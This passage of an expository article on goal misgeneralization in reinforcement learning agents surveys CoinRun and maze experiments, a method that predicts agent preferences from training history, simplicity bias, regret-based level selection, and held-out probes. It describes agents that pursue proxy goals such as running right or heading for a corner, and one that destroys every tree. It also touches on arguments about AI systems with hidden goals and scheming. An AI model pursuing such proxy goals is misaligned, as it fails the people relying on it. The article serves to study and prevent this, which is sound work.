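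In a toy case, every color has a weight of 1, every shape has a weight of 2, and the agent trains on a red cross. The denominator is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. A black cross shares only its shape with the goal, so it has $4/5 = 0.8$ of the goal's value. A red ring shares only the color and has $1/5 = 0.2$. With the fitted $\tau$, an agent offered both would take the black cross in about 57 percent of runs, the red ring in 24 percent, and neither in 18 percent.

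The same rule applies to a second stage. Suppose the agent next trains on a red ring. It already gives this object 0.2 of the full value, so training adds only the missing 0.8, again split between color and shape in a ratio of 1 to 4.

| Feature | Value after red cross only | Value after red ring only | Value after red cross, then red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Cross | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
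| Ring | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The last column shows all three effects that Brown and Young observed. The cross keeps its value, red gains value, and the ring ends up with less than it would have had alone. In this toy case, the agent values a red cross (1.16) more than the red ring (1.00) it has just trained on. Reversing the order of the stages would swap the values of the cross and the ring. The order would make no difference if the two goals shared no feature, and in the experiments it likewise had strong effects only when the goals shared one.

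The real method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: 55 entries in $S$, plus $\tau$ and the starting value. Once fitted, it predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71 percent of pairs, or 79.03 percent excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. Excluding those runs can't change which object the agent reached more often, so the gap must come from pairs that now count as clear preferences even though the agent seldom reached either object. The scores fitted to an agent's own choices also concern only which of two objects it prefers, so their 89.73 percent is probably best compared with the 79.03. Training history therefore predicts an agent's preferences fairly well, though less accurately than the agent's own choices do.

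Brown and Young's main measure is a loss that is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. The method's loss is 0.151, and it rises only to 0.153 for agents left out of the fitting. A version given only the last stage has a loss of 0.204, which confirms that earlier training matters. A version given both stages but not their order does almost as well as the full method, with a loss of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted the method to single-stage agents and applied it to two-stage ones, the loss was 0.185, about half that of uniform guessing.

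### Why one study finds color and the other shape

Brown and Young conclude that shape mostly guides their agents, but in the color study the choice of color grid was decisive. Both teams trained convolutional networks with PPO on mazes where the goal could be anywhere, so the contradiction needs explaining.

The two studies used different pictures and network architectures. In the color study, the training goal was usually yellow or white, which a network can find in more than one grid. Brown and Young used red, blue and green, which each occupy a single grid, so their agents had no choice of grid. Their agents also saw each maze square at 16 by 16 pixels in a 128-by-128 picture, which makes shapes easy to distinguish.

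The preference for shape that Brown and Young found also depends on which shape is used. On the scale defined by their fitted weights, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, and the diamond 3.5. Blue has 4.8, red 4.5, and black, the color of the walls, only 1.6. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have reported that agents prefer color to shape. The color study used only one pair of shapes, a line and a gem.

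The studies suggest that agents learn to pursue whatever is easiest to detect in their input images, which depends on details a designer might never think about. A prior from one game shouldn't be applied to another just because the same word, such as "color", describes a feature in both.

Using only one seed per history is a more serious limitation. Brown and Young argue that their many overlapping histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is plausible for the average strength of a feature, since many agents trained on crosses. But overlapping histories don't show how much agents with the same history differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found histories for which the agents' preferences split about evenly, and a formula that maps each history to one set of preferences can't be right about both halves. Some of the method's remaining error may come from the formula and some from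 random variation between seeds, but one agent per history isn't enough to tell how much comes from each.

### Do networks prefer simple goals?

Both studies had to test similar agents to learn which goals training tends to produce. A general law about which goals networks learn would make such tests unnecessary, and the usual proposal is that networks tend to learn simple goals.

The best evidence comes from much smaller problems. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. They trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit all 64 training strings, and picking one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test strings. The trained networks did far better than chance when the true function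 was simple.

To find out why, Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. For common networks, the probability of a function $f$ falls off roughly as

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of a compressed description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. If $a$ were 1 and the bound were exact, a function that took ten more bits to describe would be about a thousand times less likely. Every function that fits the training half has the same likelihood, just as the coin and the right end do for the spectator, so the prior alone separates them. Priors measured in this way predicted quite well how complex a function the trained networks arrived at.

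*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against a different kind of prior, which holds that an AI will probably have a hidden goal because there are more possible hidden goals than acceptable ones. The seven-bit experiment shows why counting is a poor guide. Nearly all the functions that fit the training half give bad answers on the test half, but networks seldom learn them.

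The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* argues that training is more likely to produce networks with simple goals, because a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters. The networks that pursue it would therefore fill a larger region of the space of possible networks and be easier to find, just as a search in three dimensions hits a surface more easily than a line. "Go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end", which would explain why agents trained in CoinRun learned to go to the end.

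If this is right, the preference for simplicity would favor a proxy goal that is simpler than the intended goal. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that this preference can favor a simple solution over a more complex one that fits equally well and might be more robust. In the seven-bit experiment, the function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the true one.

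The bias toward simplicity may not be a general law, because it depends on how engineers build the network. Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute it to ReLU, a common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They found other components that worked better on some tasks, including some where a network would otherwise learn a shortcut. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with other components can be biased toward complex functions, depending on how large their internal values are. Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias by using a different component and larger initial weights. Image-reading agents commonly use ReLU, so the bias may well apply to them, but it may not apply to future architectures.

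It is also hard to say which goal is simpler. Carlsmith complains in his report *Scheming AIs* that discussions of the topic are often vague about what simplicity means. Mingard and colleagues could compress a 128-bit string, but nobody has done the equivalent for "reach the coin" as a rule that turns pixels into moves. Calling the right end of the level simpler after seeing the agents run there doesn't explain why they did, because one could also have called the coin simpler for being small, bright and distinctive.

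A reader of the forum post objects that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple they are. Brown and Young's results support this. An agent that has learned to pursue red crosses could drop its earlier preference for blue diamonds without losing reward, and the result would arguably be simpler. It keeps the preference because nothing in the second stage of training removes it. The post itself describes an agent that first learned the simple behavior of chopping down every tree it met. It later learned to leave some standing so that they would regrow, because this earned more reward.

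Even where the preference for simplicity holds, rival goals can be equally simple. Detecting yellow in the red grid is no simpler than detecting it in the green one, and which of the two the agent learned depended on the random seed. This suggests, though nobody has tested it, that retrained agents will learn the same goal when one of the rivals is clearly easier to learn, and different goals when none is.

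### What the spectator gains from the history

Suppose 90 of the spectator's 100 retrained agents run past the displaced coin because they are heading right, and 10 seek the coin. She can then start from odds of 9 to 1 that her own agent is heading right, instead of even odds. With a sample of that size, the true share of agents that head right is probably between about 83 and 94 percent. She still can't tell from her recordings of ordinary levels whether her own agent belongs to the majority.

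She has also needed data that the recordings lacked, so somebody had to build levels with the coin elsewhere and watch similar agents play them. The latent policy gradient method has only 57 adjustable numbers, but Brown and Young fitted them to the results of about 8 million test runs. If she already has such levels, testing her own agent on them takes less computation than training a hundred others. Forecasts from training history are more useful earlier, when designers are still choosing between training procedures and have no finished agent to test.

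Agents with rare goals are the hardest to forecast. If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a sample of 100 has about an 82 percent chance of containing no such agent. Even the sample of 512 gives only a loose estimate, since a single case is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that retraining the largest AI models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so an explanation of such a model's behavior might not hold if the model were trained again.

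## Adding training levels in which the goals come apart

Retraining agents on the same levels shows which goal a training procedure tends to produce. Designers who want a different goal can change the levels. Adding more CoinRun layouts with the coin at the right end won't help, however, because an agent that seeks the coin gets no more reward in them than one that runs to the right.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach. They then tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. Larger shares reduced it further.

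The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The attraction can't have been strong, because when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent's score hardly changed.

### How often and how far the coin has to move

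Shah and colleagues ran a replication with a different training algorithm and a network with a memory. They placed the coin at random, in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, between a starting point that they varied and the right end. Agents that trained with the coin in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. In their training levels, the coin was equally likely to be 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along, so these agents often saw it away from the right end but never in the first half of a level.

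The maze required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the upper right and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner was already an imperfect way to get the cheese.

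The layout of the games may explain the difference. An agent that runs right through a CoinRun level passes every possible coin position, so once it has also learned to take a coin when one appears, it succeeds wherever the coin is. A mouse that heads for the upper right of the maze passes only a few of the squares. If it goes there first and then looks for cheese, it earns nearly full reward in training as long as the region where the cheese is placed is small, but it fails when the cheese is at the lower left.

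If this is right, the moved coins separated only some of the goals one might care about. They ruled out "run right and ignore the coin", but the agent still starts at the left end of every level, so the coin is never behind it at the start. An agent that always runs right and collects coins on the way will therefore do about as well as one that would turn around for a coin.

The intended and proxy goals can also begin to require different behavior late in a run. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If it is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both vanish instead. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain. The researchers trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200.

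Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so the goals "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same moves. Agents trained on 25-step runs kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. Agents trained on 100-step runs had encountered situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents.

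Even in the short runs, the rewards contained enough information to identify the intended goal. The 25-step agents ate some apples and got points for them, but they never got a point for picking up a shield. However, an agent that valued shields too much lost so little reward that training did not correct it.

### When a rare level hardly affects the score

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share after training. Scale the intended goal so that its return in any level lies between 0 and 1. A level counts as distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal. Training never finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return on the training levels is within $\varepsilon$ of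 the best.

The theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can find a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal after the shift but falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than $\beta C$.

Take $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Consider a policy that plays perfectly in the 99 percent of levels that don't distinguish the goals and gets nothing in the other 1 percent. Compared with the best policy, it loses at most

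$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

on average, which is less than 0.02. The policy therefore counts as near-optimal although it fails every level that could have exposed it. If 90 percent of the levels are distinguishing after training, and a perfect policy would score 1 in each level, this policy's average falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

The same arithmetic shows how much a larger share would help. Let $g$ be a policy's average shortfall on the distinguishing levels. These levels contribute $\alpha g$ to its total shortfall, which is at most $\varepsilon$, so

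$$g \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a share of 1 percent gives a limit of 2, which excludes nothing, since no shortfall can exceed 1. A share of 10 percent gives a limit of 0.2, and a share of 50 percent gives 0.04. A designer who can't increase the share can still lower the limit by training more accurately.

The theorem establishes only that training might return a bad policy. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem doesn't model. In CoinRun, it was enough for 2 percent of training levels to separate the two goals, but that result alone doesn't show whether training was accurate to better than 0.02 or whether the network readily learned to pursue coins once some levels separated the goals.

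### Judging a policy by its worst levels

Averaging is what makes rare levels cheap to fail. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose is to judge a policy by the levels where it has the most *regret*. Regret is the shortfall between the return that a policy gets in a level and the best return obtainable there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. *Minimax regret* training aims for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. One procedure, called the adversary, chooses the mixture of training levels that gives the current agent the most regret, and another trains the agent on that mixture. Once the mouse heads for the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary can fill the training with levels that have the cheese somewhere else. The policy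 from the example, whose average shortfall was 0.01, has a regret of 1 in each of those levels.

The guarantee for this kind of training is much stronger. If a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture of levels, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. This is because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any single level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture. The converse also holds, so any method that gives this protection against every possible shift must find a minimax regret policy.

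This guarantee assumes that training has already brought the agent close to perfect performance in every level the game can produce, including those it almost never produces. An adversary therefore has to find the levels in which the agent still performs badly. If the agent's regret in the levels the adversary chooses is up to 0.3 below the true maximum, the guarantee weakens by the same amount, from 0.02 to 0.32.

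Minimax regret has another weakness when the agent can't see everything. In a level with cheese behind one of two identical doors, where the run ends once the mouse opens either one, the mouse can only guess. Its regret therefore averages 0.5 over the two versions of the level, however good it is. Minimax regret then provides no incentive to bring its regret in any other level below 0.5, so the mouse could ignore half the cheese in ordinary mazes and still count as optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest refining the rule so that it then continues to reduce regret in the remaining levels.

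When the researchers had the adversary choose the levels where the agent scored lowest, instead of those with the highest regret, the resulting agents failed even in ordinary levels. The walls in their mazes are random and sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. An adversary that looks for low scores picks these impossible mazes because no agent can score in them. They made up about 80 percent of its selection for most training mixtures, whereas about 18 percent of ordinary mazes are impossible. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because the best obtainable return in an impossible maze is also 0, so the regret is 0.

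### Plain randomization, PLR and ACCEL compared

The adversaries in the experiments were fairly simple programs. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Part of the time, it draws new levels from the generator, has the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret on each. The rest of the time, the agent trains on stored levels while PLR updates their regret estimates. PLR keeps the levels with high regret and discards the others. The agent can therefore train many times on a distinguishing level that the generator produces only once.

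*ACCEL*, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on and stores those with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits moved walls, the mouse's starting point and, in one game, individual keys and chests, but they never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but the first had to come from the generator.

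Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with plain randomization, which draws every training level from the generator. They built three games in 13-by-13 mazes, modeled on the original maze experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent and also tested 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share that plain randomization needs | Results of the regret-based methods |
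|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, usually in the top left corner | The corner | About 10 percent | All work at 1 percent, some at less |
| Cheese, usually on a dish | The dish | About 1 percent | Work at smaller shares than randomization |
| Keys and chests, usually with more chests | Keys | About 10 percent | Depend heavily on how well the method measures regret |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish or gathered surplus keys, so they had kept their skills. ACCEL worked best when the experimenters gave it the exact regret. Its agents then pursued the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share the experimenters tested.

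Training for 200 million steps takes about 6,100 rounds, each with 256 copies of the game running at once. If each copy gets a new level in each round, that makes about 1.6 million levels, and the smallest share, 0.001 percent, is about 16 of them. Plain randomization lets the agent play each of the 16 once, while ACCEL can keep them, make copies with different walls and return to them until the agent has learned to solve them.

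The extra computation is modest. In the two cheese games, a run on one graphics processor took about 80 minutes with PLR or ACCEL and about 40 with plain randomization. Running plain randomization for longer is a poor substitute. In the dish game with a share of 0.1 percent, agents trained with plain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps, as one would expect if longer training lowers $\varepsilon$. But at smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

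How many distinguishing levels an agent needs depends on how easily its network detects the proxy, so the percentages in the table don't apply generally. In the dish game, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids. The experimenters marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish in only one grid, every method was fairly robust even at small shares of distinguishing levels. Marking it in more grids made plain randomization much worse but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

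Averages over many levels can also hide individual levels where an agent does badly. The researchers tested one trained agent for each method and share in the corner game, using a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents from better methods and higher shares found the cheese in more of the places, but some did badly when it was in certain places.

### Bad estimates of regret

Calculating an agent's regret in a level requires knowing how well the best possible agent would do there. In the corner game, this requires only the length $d$ of the shortest path to the cheese, because the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. In keys and chests, the experimenters' program checked 21,600 orders in which a mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. With ten keys and ten chests, the same method would have to check about $2 \times 10^{17}$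 orders.

In most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate the highest possible return, so the methods need an estimate of regret. The estimate in these experiments is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level minus its current average return. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and has never found the cheese in a particular maze. Its highest and average returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, even though the true regret may be close to 1. The estimate is worst for an agent that misgeneralizes consistently, because such an agent never gets the higher return by accident.

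This seems to explain the failure in keys and chests. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent that gathers keys is unlikely to get a high return by luck. When the adversaries used estimated regret, they no longer favored distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than plain randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility hurt its performance, because it could adapt its levels to the mistaken estimates even more than PLR could.

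They also argue that minimax regret should become more useful as AI improves, because a more capable system would make a better adversary. The steady advantage of the stronger methods in the cheese games supports this. The keys and chests results give reason for doubt, because the estimate of the best return failed there on a task that was only a little more complex. The method will scale only if these estimates improve as fast as tasks become harder. One proposal for improving them is to train a second agent to find out what return is possible.

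### When the generator makes no distinguishing levels

At $\alpha = 0$, the generator produces no distinguishing levels, so the goals are exactly tied and an adversary that can only choose among these levels cannot separate them. In the main experiments, all the methods misgeneralized at this share. In a further experiment, ACCEL could make edits that moved the cheese to a random square, separated it from the dish or changed whether keys or chests were scarcer. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even with the estimated regret.

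The result is consistent with the symmetry argument, because these agents did train on levels with the cheese away from the corner, though the levels came from the edits instead of the generator. Somebody had to decide that edits could move the cheese, which is most of what the designers of the standard CoinRun levels failed to do for the coin. The advantage over adding levels by hand is that the designers don't need to know that the corner is a likely proxy, but the method works only if the possible edits happen to include one that moves the cheese away from it.

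Levels that move the cheese only a short way from the corner may be enough to teach the intended goal. In another variant of the corner game, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a small region around the corner. Plain randomization failed whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods still picked out these levels, and in some cases the agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

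Thinking of the right edits is harder outside a maze. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty of this approach is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity, which people often fail to do even in image classification. One of their examples arose unintentionally. An agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order trained alongside a partner that, when present, always knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always got the order wrong, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners, but the need for this is easy to see only once someone has tested the agent with a bad partner.

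Letting an agent experience situations in which the goals lead to different behavior may also be harmful. In another grid game by Shah and colleagues, a tree-chopping agent like the one mentioned earlier learns as it goes, in a world that never resets. The world can hold up to ten trees, and new ones appear faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent when nine are left, but one in a million when none are.

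While the agent was clumsy, chopping better earned more reward under both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned restraint. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered, because the experience that would have corrected its goal came only after the damage. Designers can avoid this by training the agent in a simulator first, if the simulator reproduces the relevant feature.

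### Which goals stay tied

Adding a training level helps distinguish between two goals only if they lead to different behavior on that level. In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain her past choices. Her true weights are -1, -5 and -3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both of her recorded bookings, she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. The weights 1, -5 and 2 explain these bookings equally well, but an assistant that adopts them will look for expensive night flights.

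Suppose Alice makes a third booking and chooses the cheaper of two non-stop daytime flights. This rules out any positive weight on cost, including the weight of 1. The weights -1, -5 and 2 still fit all three bookings, so the assistant may now look for cheap flights at night. A hundred more choices between daytime flights would leave her dislike of night travel just as uncertain. To resolve this, the assistant needs to see a choice that depends on how she feels about flying at night.

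Similarly, placing the coin at random separates "reach the coin" from "reach the right end", but not from goals based on features the coin always has, such as its color. An agent trained this way may pursue coins or round yellow things. An adversary that maximizes regret doesn't help here, because it can only exploit differences that occur in some level it can build. If every round yellow thing in the game is a coin, an agent that pursues round yellow things has no regret in any level.

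The reward must also be correct in the new levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. Suppose the designers want the agent to get the coin, but their program rewards it for reaching the right end of the level, a mistake that has no effect on the standard levels. When the coin is moved, the program rewards agents for running past it, so the added levels teach the wrong goal, and minimax regret training teaches it more thoroughly than plain randomization does. The researchers mention that reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases. In CoinRun the reward moves with the coin, but many tasks have no reward that follows the intended goal in this way.

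When these conditions are met, more varied training gives the spectator better evidence, but about a different agent, the one trained on the varied levels. If 2 percent of the training levels have randomly placed coins, a million recorded runs include about 20,000 that can help her tell whether the agent seeks the coin or runs right. With the symmetry argument's invented probabilities of catching a misplaced coin, 0.95 for a coin-seeker and 0.55 for a right-runner, ten catches in a row would turn even odds into more than 200 to 1 that the agent is a coin-seeker.

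Those odds apply to the agent trained on the mixed levels. The original agent has different weights, and its training never required it to look for a coin in mid-level. The new agent's success shows that this kind of network can learn to fetch a misplaced coin, so if the original agent fails to, the cause isn't necessarily an inability to recognize coins. She still has to move the coin and watch the original agent, with its weights unchanged, to find out which goal it pursues.

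## Testing a finished agent in situations kept out of training

A *held-out probe* is a test situation that never occurred in training, which the experimenter chose because rival goals call for different actions in it. The spectator's million recordings contain no such situations. To probe her CoinRun agent, she has to name the goals she wants to tell apart, such as "reach the coin" and "move right", and then find a level where they lead to different moves, for example one with the coin behind the starting point.

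She also needs to know how often an agent with no interest in the coin would touch it by accident in the same level. The closer this rate is to a coin-seeker's rate, the more levels she has to run. She must also keep levels of this kind out of training. Langosco and colleagues name only one exception in their experiments, the series in which they deliberately mixed randomly placed coins into the training levels.

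Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their maze agents on batches of 256 distinguishing levels, once by the intended goal and once by the proxy, to tell a wrong goal from lost skill. They never used the proxy score for training. Agents with low returns on the intended goal had high returns on the proxy. Low returns on both would have pointed to a capability failure.

### A wall the agent can run through

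A good example of a probe is the permeable wall that Langosco and colleagues built to distinguish the goal "move right" from "go to the wall". An agent that only moves right should pass through the wall and keep going, while one whose goal is to reach the wall should stay there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and ran through it every time.

The agent passed the wall all 114 times, so its true rate of doing so on levels of this kind is very probably above 97 percent. Random slips by a wall-seeker are unlikely to explain this streak, but a systematic mistake could. Each training run ended at the coin, just short of the wall, so a wall-seeker might never have learned to stop at the wall and might overshoot it every time. However, it would then have a reason to turn back, and this agent kept going. To check that the agent can move left at all, an experimenter could add a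 level where the only way forward begins with a few steps to the left.

In the same runs, the critic differed from the actor, with its value estimate peaking just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. The agent's moves would therefore still need to be tested even if there were evidence that the critic is correct.

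The wall test distinguished between the two goals it was designed to compare, but it did not rule out others. An agent looking for a coin beside a different wall would also have run through this one.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent can often get the coin without seeking it, so a count of collected coins is weak evidence that it partly learned the intended goal. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, but their scripted agent, which only moves right, got it in 55.50 percent.

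The gap is 3.63 percentage points. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a gap of this size with 80 percent probability and accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The standard formula for comparing two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives the number of levels each policy must play:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.489}{0.00132} \approx 2{,}900$$

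With only 100 levels per policy, the gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, roughly twice the gap itself.

With 50,000 levels per policy, chance no longer plausibly explains the gap. The standard agent may be slightly drawn to the coin, or it may just survive longer than the script and so run into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible because the script never learned to avoid monsters or lava.

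The invisible-coin baseline that Langosco and colleagues used avoids this problem. The same trained agent plays with visible and invisible coins, so its skill is the same in both conditions and any difference must come from seeing the coin. The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between studies. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from that of Langosco and colleagues, and that a member of the earlier team confirmed the two studies had used different baselines.

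An experimenter can learn much more per level from what the agent does after missing the coin than from whether it catches the coin. In one level shown by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent jumps against the right wall indefinitely while the coin is in view behind the agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin-seeker in this position turns back 90 percent of the time and a right-runner 2 percent of the time. A single return would favor the coin hypothesis by 45 to 1, and a single failure to return would favor the right-runner hypothesis by about 10 to 1. By comparison, an agent that catches the coin 59.13 percent of the time is only 1.07 times as likely to catch it in a given level as one that catches it 55.50 percent of the time.

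Armstrong and colleagues use this level as an illustration and don't report how often the agent ignored a coin behind it. Their conclusion that the agent was following "go to the right" is probably correct, but a count over a few dozen such levels would have supported it better than the comparison over 50,000.

### Generating the rival goals automatically

So far, a person has had to think of the rival goals. Armstrong and colleagues tested a method that generates them, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent first trained on standard levels, where it learned which situations bring reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward information, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with those from the standard levels and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded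 to reaching the right end and getting the coin.

The agent can then show a person two images, one that scores highly under each hypothesis, and the person picks the right one, which provides one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. On 50,000 other such levels, it got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. A "prudent" version, which trained on the average of the two hypotheses without a human answer, got the coin 65.42 percent of the time.

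Armstrong and colleagues describe the first result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. They get this figure by subtracting the script's 55.50 percent from both agents' rates, which leaves 16.20 and 3.63 points. Without that subtraction, the ACE agent collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent. It still missed more than a quarter of them, and the score doesn't distinguish the times it died from the times it ran past the coin. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin, which is better evidence that its goal had changed.

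The prudent version works best when an agent can serve both goals. If a maze had cheese at one end and the favored corner at the other, and the run ended when the mouse reached either one, averaging the two rewards would not help the mouse choose.

The human can answer with little effort because the algorithm has already done the harder part, reducing all possible goals to two. How it does this is not public, since ACE is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company of two of the five researchers. Armstrong and colleagues relate it to published "diversification" methods, some of which train a model to make several predictions that fit the labeled data but disagree on unlabeled data. They hope ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization, but they tested it on one game, in which the two candidate goals were already well known.

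The ACE agent trained on levels with moved coins, so those levels were no longer a held-out test for it. ACE can repair an agent once someone has new levels of the relevant kind, even without rewards for them.

### Choosing the levels that reveal the most

Some research on inverse reinforcement learning addresses the choice of test levels more generally, by letting the learner choose which environments to observe someone in.

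*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares two AI systems that are trying to learn a person's reward, one that chooses the person's tasks and one that is given them. The system that chooses can design tasks in which the person decides, in every state, whether to stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. It adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes whether the person stays. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so if the values lie between -1 and 1, four tasks are enough to determine each one to within 0.1.

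If the system doesn't choose its own tasks, it may never identify the reward. For example, if it faces the same task every day, it can copy the person perfectly after one demonstration but learns nothing more about what the person values. The paper still gives an upper bound on how often the system will act badly enough to need correcting. With ten unknown reward values and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1,060 corrections, which may be far more than would occur in practice.

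An experimenter testing a finished agent like the CoinRun network can change only the levels. Offering bonuses, which a person could take into account, would not work because the network cannot learn that a square is now worth more.

Amin and Singh tried this in their 10-by-10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their program kept track of which rewards still fit everything observed. For each new maze, it compared several layouts and chose the one that would rule out the most rewards even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The program had reached 0.97 after only 16 mazes, while the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.

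Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste effort on differences that never affect anyone's choices. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment in which the learner's uncertainty would cost the most. They choose the environment $T$ that achieves

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

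The expression in brackets is the regret of policy $\pi$ if the true reward is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages it over the rewards the learner still considers possible. Suppose the spectator considers the goals "coin" and "right end" equally likely, each worth 1. When the coin is at the right end, one policy satisfies both goals, so the lowest average regret is 0 and the level is useless as a test. When the coin and the right end lie in opposite directions and there is time to reach only one, every policy fails at least one goal, and the lowest average regret is 0.5. The formula selects the second level and, like the regret-based training methods, avoids impossible levels.

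Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method in a maze with three goal squares, several strips of lava and movable obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the other two. With randomly placed obstacles, the learner still didn't find all the goals, and some of the mazes were impossible to solve. With mazes chosen by the formula, the learner located all three goals and the lava after three rounds.

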